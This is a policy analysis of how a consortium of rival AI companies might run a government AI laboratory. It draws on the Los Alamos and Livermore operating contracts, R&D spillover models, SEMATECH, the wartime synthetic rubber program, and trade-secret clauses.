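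An AI company would need other reasons to join. It might want government data, a large computer that someone else pays for, or experience with classified work that leads to later sales. It might also not want to be left out if its rivals joined. The Livermore agreement lets members share income from licensing the laboratory's inventions where the government contract allows the operating company to keep that income. For AI, this could be worth more than the fee.

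Appeals to patriotism have worked before. President Truman personally asked the heads of companies such as DuPont and General Electric to assign their best technical experts to the nuclear weapons effort, according to a history of these contracts from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The industry's commitments to the Genesis Mission also suggest that AI companies will contribute to a public program without a management fee. However, a company that joins for data, influence or future sales has little reason to care whether its grade is 89 or 92 percent, so the government would lose one of its usual means of control.

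### Who pays when something goes wrong

A limited liability company normally shields its owners from its debts. The joint company that runs a laboratory has few assets, so this protection would leave the government with almost nothing to claim. The NNSA therefore requires each member to sign a performance guarantee, a promise to answer for the joint company's obligations. According to Los Alamos National Security's *Performance Guarantee Agreement* (2005), all four members supplied a guarantee and three years of annual reports with their bid for Los Alamos.

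The value of a corporate guarantee depends on which company in the group signs it. Bechtel's came from Bechtel National, a subsidiary that works mainly for governments, not from the parent corporation. An agency dealing with AI companies would have to check that the signing company had enough money to honor its guarantee, particularly if a developer created a subsidiary just for this work.

If a member has to pay under its guarantee and the joint company cannot cover the bill, the other members repay part of it in proportion to their profit shares. For example, if Bechtel paid the government $10 million, the university would owe Bechtel about $3.6 million and the two smaller firms would owe it about $1.1 million each, so Bechtel would bear about $4.2 million. If the university and Bechtel call for more capital to cover a loss, the smaller firms have ten days to pay their shares.

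Eklund and Oakley describe these risks as modest. The members may have to cover fines, civil penalties for breaking safety or security rules, and spending that the government refuses to repay. Both sides set the maximum fee on the understanding that probable earnings would cover such costs. Jacobson likewise wrote in Exchange Monitor that the fees at Los Alamos and Livermore were high because fixing two troubled laboratories was risky and difficult.

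AI developers would probably object to another clause in the Lawrence Livermore National Security agreement, which bars members from recovering lost profits or lost opportunities from each other. If one company's carelessness caused another to lose its technical lead, the injured company could seek a court order and some kinds of damages, but not compensation for lost sales, which would be most of the harm.

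Nuclear accidents could cost far more than any fee, so Congress moved most of that risk to the government. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability for a nuclear incident and indemnifies contractors and subcontractors at the major weapons sites. According to Eklund and Oakley, the university and other contractors have long required this protection before accepting nuclear work.

The act would not apply if an intruder used a laboratory's AI model to shut down a hospital, because that is not a nuclear incident. The nearest existing authority may be Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets agencies with defense functions indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. It is unclear whether the misuse of an AI model would qualify, and a laboratory with civilian purposes might not. Without a clear answer, a large AI company would be risking its own assets to back the joint company in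 return for a small fee.

A law modeled on Price-Anderson would be hard to write for AI. A reactor accident happens at a known place and time, and investigators can usually trace the release to its source. A copied model can run on thousands of computers, and the harm may come years later from a version that an outsider has modified. Congress would have to decide whether the indemnity covered released models, stolen models and modified versions of either. It would also have to decide how much of the loss the members should still bear, since a full indemnity would weaken their reason to be careful.

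### Los Alamos under the consortium

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 for a fee of less than $10 million a year. The new operator, Los Alamos National Security, could earn about $60 million. The NNSA told the National Research Council that it had raised the fee to attract industrial bidders. At Livermore, the fee rose from less than $10 million to about $40 million when a joint company took over.

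The new contracts also brought other costs. A private contractor had to pay New Mexico's gross receipts tax, from which the university had been exempt, and the government had to put $30 million into a pension fund at each laboratory. The National Research Council put the combined effect on the laboratories' budgets at around $100 million a year but warned that a fair comparison with earlier costs was difficult. It estimated the added overhead at Livermore at $70 million, while the laboratory's director put it at $130 million. Lower federal payments into the university's pension system offset much of the increase for the government, but the laboratories did not receive those savings.

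On February 14, 2014, a drum of plutonium-contaminated waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Exchange Monitor reported that a subcontractor had packed the drum badly. The release contaminated 21 workers, according to *More WIPP Fallout*, by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The repository stayed closed for about three years.

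The NNSA judged this a "first-degree performance failure", a category that includes damage or cleanup costs of more than $2.5 million. It paid the operator $6.25 million for the year out of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The NNSA cut both the fixed fee and the graded part. The laboratory's director told employees that the lab was rated "unsatisfactory" for operations and infrastructure, although some other parts of the evaluation were favorable (Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Performance Takes Hit From WIPP Incident Despite Exceeding Expectations*).

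The operator also lost contract time. The NNSA refused it a one-year extension, though it had previously granted such extensions almost as a formality, and withdrew one that the operator had already earned. That moved the end of the contract to October 1, 2017, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015). The operator had not fully earned some of the earlier extensions. In POGO's *LANS' performance award fees for FY 2014* (2014), a letter to the energy secretary, watchdog groups complained that the NNSA had granted them by waiving its performance standards. Congress later required the agency to report any such waiver, which effectively ended the practice, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014).

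The $57 million loss was a severe penalty by the standards of these contracts, but small compared with the damage. The watchdog group cited an estimate that reopening the repository would cost half a billion dollars, and expected that figure to double. Even if the NNSA had withheld the entire fee, it would have recovered only about an eighth of the half billion. Withholding a fee can punish an operator for a disaster without making it bear the full cost, and a serious accident with an AI model could cost more than this one.

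The laboratory also mishandled plutonium and mistakenly sent nuclear material to other federal sites on a commercial cargo plane, according to *New $2.5B contract awarded to manage nuclear weapons lab* (Montoya Bryan, 2018). It produced no plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, between 2011 and that report because of safety problems and concerns about accountability. Federal officials announced in 2015 that they would not renew the contract, which could have run until 2026, and the consortium left in 2018.

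### Triad since 2018

The NNSA's draft terms for the next contract capped the fee at $30 million a year, but companies objected and the final terms allowed up to $50 million, Exchange Monitor reported. The agency received four acceptable bids and chose Triad in June 2018. Triad's owners are nonprofits, but by 2024 it was earning about five times what the university had once received for the same laboratory, without adjusting for inflation or growth in the work.

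Triad's contract had an initial five-year term and five one-year options. The NNSA exercised all five options at once, extending the contract to November 1, 2028, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*. In the year to September 2025, Triad delivered its first "diamond-stamped" plutonium pit almost three months early. The stamp marks a part as acceptable for the weapons stockpile. Triad also met its pit production goals for the year.

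The same evaluation lists many faults. Workers at the plutonium facility broke operating procedures, tore gloves in the sealed boxes used for handling radioactive material, and had contamination problems. Failures to isolate electrical equipment led to shocks. Several construction projects ran late and over budget, and Triad carried out only five of ten planned experiments at one major test facility. NNSA still gave Triad 89 percent of the graded fee, so a good overall grade is weak evidence that a laboratory has solved its safety problems.

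### What three reviews found

The National Research Council committee visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, where it spoke with dozens of scientists and engineers. It also read the contracts and questioned the three directors at length about their incentives. Some current and former staff feared that managers would pursue the fee at the expense of science. The committee repeatedly asked for specific examples, received none, and concluded that it had no evidence of such a bias. It also found no lasting rise in departures. About 4 percent of staff left Los Alamos each year, and turnover at Livermore had fallen back after a peak of about 5 percent.

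Its method had limits, because managers may not notice or admit that a fee affects them. Still, the result is believable because so little of the fee depended on science. A government could learn less from it about a consortium of AI rivals, because the committee looked for bias from a fee of tens of millions of dollars, whereas the members of an AI laboratory would be protecting businesses worth many billions.

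The committee was more worried about the government, because it found that federal officials had lost trust in the laboratories and supervised them so closely that staff needed approval to work at home or buy office supplies. Many of the worst problems were common to all three laboratories, including Sandia, which Lockheed Martin ran alone and where the fee had hardly changed since 1993. The committee therefore concluded that the new contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore had not caused these problems.

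In 2014 a panel created by Congress and co-chaired by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies also described the relationship between the NNSA and its contractors as "dysfunctional". The panel made 19 main recommendations in five areas, according to Mies's *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2016). It was criticizing the governance of the whole weapons complex, including sites with quite different owners, rather than for-profit consortia in particular. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) reported that a later panel found the relationship had improved.

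The NNSA's own staff later judged the fee more harshly. In *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, Barela, Ho and colleagues (2022) drew on more than 250 interviews with senior leaders and experts from the government and its contractors. They reported that the graded fee motivated neither most of the workforce nor the top managers, but created tension between managers and boards that wanted high scores. The leaders of every site but one said that the parent companies gave them no substantive or lasting benefit. The only advantage the interviewers heard of was that higher fees had attracted more bidders.

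Barela and colleagues recommended a return to fixed fees, with five-year contracts and five-year extensions for good performance. They found that a new competition distracts the leaders for about two years, and that 70 to 120 senior employees at each site must leave or reapply for their jobs. At an AI laboratory, two years could span several generations of models.

Laboratory managers have an interest in saying that their parent companies are useless, because those companies supervise them. Their view may also apply less to an AI laboratory. Los Alamos already employed the leading experts on its work when the consortium arrived, but a new AI laboratory would have to get many of its experts from the companies in its consortium.

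### Did the consortium cause the trouble?

Comparison with other operators weakens the case against Los Alamos National Security. Its critics can point out that the fee rose sixfold when commercial firms arrived and that a drum burst eight years later.

| Operator | Owners | Yearly fee | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California at Los Alamos, until 2006 | One public university | Less than $10 million | Safety and security lapses |
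| Los Alamos National Security, 2006–2018 | University and three firms | About $60 million in most years | Drum release, lost contract |
| Triad at Los Alamos, since 2018 | Nonprofit and two universities | About $50 million | Grades near 90%, continuing safety faults |
| Lawrence Livermore National Security, since 2007 | University and three firms | About $40–47 million | High grades, some security faults |

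Both weapons laboratories had suffered security and safety lapses before the firms arrived, according to Jacobson, and the government brought in industrial partners at Los Alamos partly to improve safety and management. The consortium inherited these problems and failed to fix them. The University of California has been a member of every operator the laboratory has had, so the 2006 change did not fully replace one kind of operator with another.

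Livermore is a better test, because its joint company had the same four founding members as the one at Los Alamos and nearly the same agreement. In the year of the drum accident, Livermore's operator earned 91 percent of the fee for its main weapons goal and met the condition for an extra contract year, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee*. It still runs the laboratory, though Tri-Valley CAREs pointed out that the 2025 evaluation criticized its tracking of nuclear material and slow responses to security incidents. Livermore has not had a similar disaster, which suggests that joint ownership by commercial firms is not enough to cause one.

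The Livermore contract, however, covered research and development, while Los Alamos also made a small number of plutonium pits and might have had to make more. Production involves more plutonium and waste than research does, so it creates more chances for a serious accident. Profit-seeking owners might therefore be a poor choice for Los Alamos even if they did well at Livermore.

Federal supervision also changed during these years. The National Research Council described a loss of trust, and Barela and colleagues found that many decisions had moved from the sites to NNSA headquarters and that an emphasis on compliance made people at both levels avoid risks. These changes may have left managers with less time and authority to deal with hazards, and they affected laboratories whether or not a consortium ran them.

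The change to Triad, which has nonprofit owners, does not settle whether the profit motive affected safety either. After the accident, the Department of Energy took the cleanup of old nuclear waste out of the Los Alamos contract and gave it to another contractor a few months before Triad took over. Triad therefore never had the whole job at which its predecessor failed. Its own evaluations also found faults, which show that nonprofit ownership did not end the laboratory's safety problems. The record covers only two laboratories and one disastrous accident, which is too little to separate a modest effect of the profit motive from the effects of riskier work, closer federal control and bad luck.

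## Why rivals hold back effort and talent in joint research

What a government would most want from a consortium of AI companies is the best work of their best people, which is harder to write into a contract than votes, fees and guarantees. Each company would have a reason to hold back, because its competitors in the consortium could also use what it helped build. Economists have modeled this problem since the 1980s, and two large American research programs show how rival companies behaved when they faced it.

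### A model of two competing firms

In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin describe two firms that sell the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and part of one firm's saving spills over to the other without payment. The symbols are:

- **a** is the price at which customers would buy nothing, and **b** is how far the price falls with each extra unit sold.
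- **A** is the cost of making one unit before any research.
- **x** is the amount that a firm's own research takes off its unit cost.
- **β** is the share of that saving that the other firm also gets, between 0 and 1.
- **γ** sets the price of research. A firm pays γx²/2, so doubling x quadruples the bill.

If each firm chooses its research alone, to maximize its own profit, both choose:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

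If they choose research together, to maximize their combined profit, but still compete for customers, both choose:

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

Suppose b is 1, γ is 2, and the gap between a and A is $100. The table shows how much each firm's research reduces its own unit cost.

| Spillover (β) | Each firm chooses alone | The firms choose together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $26 | $16 |
| 0.5 | $22 | $22 |
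| 0.8 | $18 | $31 |

When little of the benefit of a firm's research spills over to its rival, the research mainly helps the firm take the rival's customers. Firms that decide together count that loss as their own, so they do 40 percent less research than firms that decide alone. When most of the benefit spills over, a firm deciding alone ignores its rival's gain and does too little research. Deciding together corrects this and raises research by 78 percent. The effect reverses at β = 0.5, where half the benefit spills over and one firm's research neither helps nor hurts the other's profit.

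Cooperation also changes how much customers buy. At a spillover of 0.2, it reduces the amount the firms sell by nearly 10 percent, and at 0.8 it increases sales by about 19 percent. Both firms do too little research in every case. At 0.2, the research level that would be best for firms and customers combined is $47, well above what the firms choose alone or together.

Spillover from frontier AI companies' training methods is probably low as long as the companies can keep those methods secret. If so, companies that agreed on a research budget but kept separate laboratories would tend to do less research than they do now. A joint laboratory is different because it also lets the companies share results more freely.

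### Why a member might break its promise

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction under the same title, discuss what determines β. General research spills over more than work on a specific product, and firms that cooperate share more than firms that do not. In a fully integrated laboratory β could reach 1, so that each firm gets the whole benefit of the other's research.

With β at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, each firm's research saves $40 per unit if the two firms choose the amount together, but only $14 if each decides its own contribution. Each firm also benefits from the other's research, so its unit costs fall by a total of $80 in the first case and $29 in the second. With two separate laboratories and a spillover of 0.2, they would fall by $32, slightly more than in the second case. Flamm and Wang (2003), reviewing later models in *SEMATECH Revisited*, similarly report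 that a joint venture produces the most useful research when its members commit to a common budget, and the least when each decides what to give.

A commitment is hard to enforce if the members cannot see one another's effort. Suppose two companies, A and B, each promise the $40 effort, but either could secretly cut its effort to the $14 level. The table shows their profits under the same formulas, scaled so that each earns 100 if both keep the promise.

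| | B keeps its promise | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A 100, B 100 | A 52, B 122 |
| **A holds back** | A 122, B 52 | A 82, B 82 |

A and B each earn more by holding back, whatever the other does, so both end up with 82 when they could have had 100.

On this scale, companies with separate laboratories and a spillover of 0.2 would earn only 62 each. They would therefore prefer a joint laboratory in which everyone holds back, because each saves money on research, even though the laboratory achieves less. A government should not assume that a laboratory is doing good research because its members are happy to stay.

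The model leaves out factors that would make the problem worse in AI. It treats research as an amount that firms can observe and agree on, so it does not account for differences in staff quality. It also assumes that savings add up smoothly, whereas AI companies may be in a race in which most of the reward goes to whoever is first. In such a race, a company with a small lead could lose most of its advantage by sharing one result.

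Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that the two firms are identical and do all their research under one arrangement. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, extend the model to firms of different sizes. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* considers firms that do joint and private research at the same time. In that model, each kind of research makes the other more valuable. Joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total, and its share rises with the spillover. An AI company might likewise contribute to a public laboratory while continuing its own research, but the spillover would affect how much it contributed.

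### What the chip makers shared in SEMATECH

Fourteen US chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988, when Japanese producers were quickly gaining market share. The Department of Defense paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and the members still did most of their research in-house.

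Members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for periods of 6 to 30 months. In a government survey, several executives said that know-how spread most easily through personal contact and that the staff loans had been useful. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed that membership had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production.

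Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor, which did not join, said that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Their statements help to explain why some firms stayed out, but neither those statements nor a count of the staff in Austin shows whether the members sent their own best engineers.

At first, SEMATECH bought chip-making machines, experimented with them on its own production line and passed the results to its members. Around 1990, it began to pay equipment suppliers to develop better machines instead. Projects with suppliers received about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million in 1989. Its spending on equipment for its own experiments fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

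The official aim was to strengthen American suppliers, but the change also made it easier for rivals to cooperate. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices could both buy a better machine without telling each other how they used it. Flamm and Wang describe members that funded common projects while competing through internal research, which they tried to keep from leaking. Irwin and Klenow estimated, in work they summarize in *Sematech* (1996), that most production knowledge stays inside the firm and only part of it reaches competitors, so chip makers had something to protect.

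LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that it had turned from developing processes for more advanced chips to giving equipment companies cash. The research was also fairly short-term, with about 80 percent of funds going to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

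Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH membership affected companies' research spending. They compared 71 firms, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993, and controlled for each firm's usual spending, its age and the year. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or $300 million a year, and concluded that the consortium mainly spared its members from repeating one another's work.

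Flamm and Wang reworked the data and found that 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. One of the main results, a fall of about one percentage point, shrank to almost nothing when they re-estimated it. They added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the results still changed with the sample and the method. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

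Even a precise figure would not show whether the cooperation was good for research, because members would spend less if they had stopped duplicating work, but also if they had agreed to compete less hard. Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and gave more than before. That is good evidence that SEMATECH was worth the money to them, but weaker evidence that they shared their most valuable methods, because better equipment alone could have justified the dues.

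### Synthetic rubber in war and peace

The wartime synthetic rubber program is closer to what a government might want for AI, because competing companies ran plants that the government owned. More than 95 percent of the world's natural rubber came from areas that Japan threatened or soon conquered. The US government therefore paid for almost all of 51 synthetic rubber plants, covered their operating costs and leased them to companies for a dollar a year, according to *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* in American Affairs. Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the attorney general approved an antitrust exemption that let the companies pool their patents.

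Synthetic rubber production grew from 230 tons in 1941 to about 770,000 tons in 1944, but the start was slower than planned. Robert Solo, an economist who examined the program for a Senate subcommittee, puts 1943 output at 217,235 tons, 37 percent of the target, in *Synthetic Rubber* (1959). He mainly blames bad planning and shortages of equipment, labor and raw materials. Rivalry was also a problem. According to Time's *The Die Is Cast*, chemical companies did not want to share secrets with the oil companies.

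The exchange of information worked well enough among the largest firms, which set up a committee for it. Newcomers had to request specific data from a part-time technical adviser, so they needed to know already that the data existed. Patent royalties also discouraged companies from using one another's ideas. Each producer of butadiene, a main ingredient of synthetic rubber, received a flat eighth of a cent per pound and passed part of it to the owners of any processes it used. A company that switched to a rival's better process would lose some of this royalty and gain nothing from the lower production costs, because the government paid those costs.

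Solo is most critical of the research. By 1952 the government had spent nearly $41 million on it, more than half of that at private companies. Their contracts required the companies to share what they found in this work, and they earned the same whether or not they found anything.

Solo traced the two most important advances after the war to firms outside the research program. Phillips Petroleum developed "cold rubber", a harder-wearing rubber made at a low temperature. General Tire developed a cheaper rubber extended with oil, with help from a for-profit Canadian state-owned company. Both American firms later accepted government research contracts, and Solo found no record of another significant advance from either.

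Goodrich could have been first with both cold rubber and oil-extended rubber. Its research managers told Solo that the company had held nine patents on a cold process before the war but had not pursued it afterward because its government contract left it no way to profit from it. The idea for oil-extended rubber came from a Goodrich chemist named Pfau, who took it to General Tire when Goodrich's managers showed no interest.

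The program's main goal was to develop a synthetic material that could fully replace natural rubber in heavy tires. It had not done so when the government sold the plants in 1955. Six months later, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced that they had developed one. All three had been taking government research money, and the Justice Department sued Goodrich over the rights. Solo leaves open whether the companies had misused public funds or withheld results they owed the government, but in either case the program did not get their best work.

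This was not a controlled experiment, and Solo acknowledges that the firms that stayed outside the program may have been the ones that expected to profit most from their research. American Affairs gives the program more credit, noting that companies were selling 90 varieties of the main synthetic rubber by 1953. But *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (Morris, 2017) also concludes that the cooperative research failed and that competition is better at producing new ideas.

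The difference between production and research makes sense. During the war, the government could count the tons each plant delivered, but it had no similar way to tell from a research report whether a company had left out its best idea.

### What an AI company would contribute

Computing time would be the easiest thing for an AI company to give, as the pledges to the Genesis Mission suggest. The laboratory could count the chips and hours it received. A member might still offer its older chips, or hours when its own demand was low, so the agreement would have to specify the type of chip and when it would be available.

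The people each company must contribute would be much harder to specify. jhallard (2026), a former technical worker at a frontier AI company, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the knowledge of a handful of researchers can decide whether a company is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack, and that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. These are one insider's impressions, but if they are even roughly right, a promise to send ten researchers would mean little, because a company could send ten capable people and still keep those who matter most.

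Lending a star researcher is also risky for the employer. The researcher would spend months beside competitors' staff, and California's rules make it easy for companies to hire each other's people. A 30-month loan, the longest at SEMATECH, could leave the researcher out of touch with the employer's methods. Each company would also want to send people who could learn a lot from the others while revealing little. A new graduate who asks good questions might do this better than the head of a training team.

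The members would have a similar reason to delay sharing their methods. Suppose a company finds a technique that halves the computing needed to train a model, and expects its competitors to discover it within a year. It would give up a year's lead by telling the joint laboratory at once. If it waited a year, it would lose almost nothing by sharing the technique and could still claim to have made a valuable contribution. The other members could not complain about the delay unless they knew the technique existed. Those members would have the same incentive to wait, so the laboratory might end up with methods that were all about a year old.

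A year is a long time in this industry. jhallard expects a model handed to the government would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. Older methods might suit military systems that need reliability more than the newest abilities, but they would be a poor basis for a laboratory meant to match or overtake its own members.

Members would have more reason to share work that none of them sells, such as tests for dangerous abilities or ways to protect computers from intruders. Flamm and Wang point out that sharing this kind of groundwork can even lead to more private research. For example, suppose each of two companies would have to spend $30 million on the same safety tests and $20 million on its own product, which would bring in $45 million. Neither would go ahead alone. If they split the cost of the tests, each would spend $35 million and make a $10 million profit.

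### When rivals might give their best

The rubber program also shows that companies may give up valuable property in an emergency. In 1943 Standard Oil of New Jersey licensed its main synthetic rubber patents to the government free of charge for the life of the patents. But the government had already seized them as German property, so Standard was settling a dispute as well as helping the war effort.

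A comparable danger could make each AI company care more about the joint laboratory's success than about its own lead. In the model's terms, each would count part of the others' gain as its own. This could happen if someone used a stolen AI model in a devastating attack, or if the companies believed that a hostile country was about to overtake them all. But the fear would have to last. The rubber companies pooled their patents within months of Pearl Harbor, but the research that disappointed Solo came mostly after the war, when the companies were preparing to compete for customers and for the government's plants.

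The government could instead order the companies to contribute. It could check whether they had delivered a model or whether a researcher had turned up for work, but not whether the researcher was trying hard. jhallard imagines officials forcing a developer to modify a model against its wishes. The staff comply, but they work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and take twice as long, and then some of the senior researchers leave. This hypothetical case resembles Solo's account of Goodrich, which carried out its assigned projects and reported the results but did not pursue its better ideas.

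Money can secure some kinds of contribution. SEMATECH made dues compulsory because, as Irwin and Klenow explain, members would have paid almost nothing and relied on the others if dues had been voluntary. Federal matching funds also increased the amount of research each member's dollar paid for. A government could offer AI companies similar terms and pay more for better people and newer methods, but it would need officials able to judge both. Solo thought the lack of such officials was one of the rubber program's main weaknesses. In AI, many of the people who could make those judgments already work for the companies they would be judging.

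## Keeping each member's trade secrets from the others

A company that lent its best researchers to a joint laboratory would worry about what its competitors learned from them. Livermore's members deal with this in a four-page non-disclosure agreement attached to the Lawrence Livermore National Security agreement. That arrangement suits firms in different lines of business, but AI companies would be protecting the same kinds of secrets from one another and would have to share some of them to train a model.

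### What the companies would need to protect

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Needed to train a model jointly? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run or modify the model at once | Only if the new model starts from a member's existing one |
| Training methods | Build a better model with less computing | Yes, at least those used in the joint run |
| Training data | Copy it, or buy from the same sources | Yes, though not every member has to see it |
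| Evaluation results | Learn which abilities and weaknesses to work on | Yes for the joint model, no for members' own models |
| Product plans | Adjust its own prices and release dates | No |

The members could withhold their existing weights by training a new model from scratch, but they could not withhold their training methods. Someone at the laboratory has to choose the model's design, the mix of data and the settings for the run, and the people who repair a failing run must know all of these. Failed experiments are also worth protecting, because if company A learns that company B dropped a method after six months of work, A can avoid repeating that work.

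Foreign spies also want the companies' trade secrets. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes unreleased weights and training data as high-value targets, and notes that OpenAI has reported intrusions aimed at details of its model designs. A laboratory that held several companies' methods would be a more valuable target than any one company.

### What Livermore's agreement protects

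The non-disclosure agreement covers information that a member or the joint company does not routinely give to outsiders except in confidence, including technical information that a member has developed or controls. The owner must conspicuously mark documents, files and storage devices when disclosing them. Anyone who reveals a secret in conversation must identify it as proprietary at the time and confirm this in writing within 30 days. Only cost and rate information is protected without a mark.

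Marking information as confidential works for companies that exchange reports, but researchers training a model together might explain dozens of small tricks a day at a whiteboard. Each trick would need a spoken warning and later a written one, and a trick that someone forgot to confirm in writing would probably lose its protection.

A member that receives marked information may use it only to prepare the bid and to meet its obligations under the members' agreement and the government contract. It must protect the information as carefully as it protects its own, and with at least reasonable care. These duties last for ten years after receipt, even if the members' agreement ends sooner, unless the owner releases the information in writing. The owner can demand its documents back at any time. Sharing a secret gives the other members no license to it or ownership of it.

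For AI companies, enforcement in the first few months would matter more than the ten-year term. The members accept that money may not make up for a breach, so an injured member can ask a court to stop the misuse without posting a bond, but it cannot recover lost profits. A court could order a company to return a document, but the company's engineers would still know what they had read.

A combination of features can be a trade secret even when each feature is public. This would benefit AI companies, because many training recipes probably combine published techniques in an unpublished way.

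Rival AI companies would have more trouble with the disclosure clause, under which no member has to reveal its secrets unless the main agreement requires it. The clause does little harm at Livermore, because BWXT can help run a nuclear facility without teaching the university how to do it. At an AI laboratory, every member could use it to withhold its best methods. A government that wanted those methods would have to replace the clause with a duty to share them.

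### The right to inspect the company's records

Section 12.6(f) of the main agreement gives each member the right to inspect, copy and audit the joint company's records, and to inspect its facilities and work locations. The member must make a reasonable request, pay its own expenses and come during business hours. Owners who have guaranteed the joint company's obligations have good reason to want this right, since they may have to pay if the company breaks a safety rule.

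The section makes no exception for records that hold another member's secrets. The non-disclosure agreement forbids passing secrets to a "third party" without the owner's consent, but a fellow member is probably not a third party. The limits on use would still apply to whatever the inspecting member copied, but an engineer from company B could learn how company A trains its models by reading the records of a training run that A designed. An AI consortium would need to confine inspections to accounts and legal compliance, or leave them to an outside auditor.

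### What a researcher can carry home

Suppose a researcher from company A spends a year at the laboratory and learns from company B's staff that presenting data in a certain order halves the cost of a training run. The researcher returns to A without any documents, and three months later A changes the order of its data. B complains, and A replies that another of its teams had the same idea.

The Livermore agreement lets a member use what its employees develop independently, but only if those employees had no access to the secret, "directly or indirectly". The member must also give the owner 30 days' written notice before relying on this exception. Even if A is honest, it might fail the access test, because a returning researcher talks to colleagues and B could argue that all of them had indirect access. If A is dishonest, it could change its data without telling B, since B cannot see inside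 A's training runs.

A dispute in September 2026 raised the same difficulty. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on a personal project on the equations of fluid flow, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. By mid-August they had shown that solutions to two related sets of equations can "blow up", or reach infinite values in a finite time, under a smooth outside force, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. On September 3, amid rumors of a breakthrough at Anthropic, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the project was a private one. Three days later OpenAI told him that it had proved this kind of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a million-dollar prize.

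Buckmaster says that he knew of almost nobody else taking this route and that the pair had put all their drafts into Codex. He also says OpenAI conceded that it began work after hearing of their success. He asked whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions and, by his account, got no answer. He does not accuse OpenAI of theft and says he does not know whether it used his data, according to a Russian-language report, The Insider's *Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?*

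OpenAI denies consulting the pair's data to obtain its result. It said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Both statements could be true, because a model can learn from users' data during training without anyone consulting that data for a particular result. OpenAI could also have reached the idea without the pair's drafts, because the pair had built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

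Outsiders cannot settle the question, and OpenAI may not be able to either. If Buckmaster's account of the timing is right, the news that someone had succeeded was enough to prompt a competitor to start work, and marking the drafts confidential would not have prevented that.

The Livermore agreement, which members wrote in 2006, tests only whether a company's *employees* had access to a secret. That test would not cover a secret that reached a member's AI model through laboratory files in its training data. OpenAI trains on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on content from business accounts, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. A joint laboratory would need a stricter rule, because its staff would probably write code with a tool sold by one member, and that member could then hold a record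 of everyone's work.

AI companies already withhold some evidence about their own research from the public. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of a risk report but showed them to METR, an independent evaluator, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also gave METR some results of its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. In a consortium, Anthropic would have to decide whether to show such evidence to partners that are also its competitors.

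### Barriers inside the laboratory

METR's work suggests a partial remedy, in which a neutral party sees the secrets and passes on only its conclusions. Companies planning a merger often use a similar arrangement called a "clean team". Its members, who may be outside advisers or staff with no role in pricing or sales, study both companies' data and release only approved summaries.

A clean team could compare the AI companies' proposed model designs and tell the board which performed best. The losing companies would have to accept the team's judgment without seeing the evidence. The team could not keep the winning design secret for long, because the laboratory's staff would learn it once they began training the model.

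Separate work areas would keep each member's team out of the others' files. One company might prepare the data while another designed the model. However, the best design depends on the data, and when a model performs badly, the two teams have to share details of their work to find out why.

A member could also let the laboratory use its model through an interface and keep the weights on its own machines. That would be enough for many safety tests, but not for research that examines or changes the model's internal workings. A competitor could still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, a practice called distillation. Some government work requires the model to be on the government's own computers, and Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS. OpenAI's competitors own no part of the company that operates Los Alamos,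 but if they did and had an inspection right like Livermore's, they could ask to see the facility.

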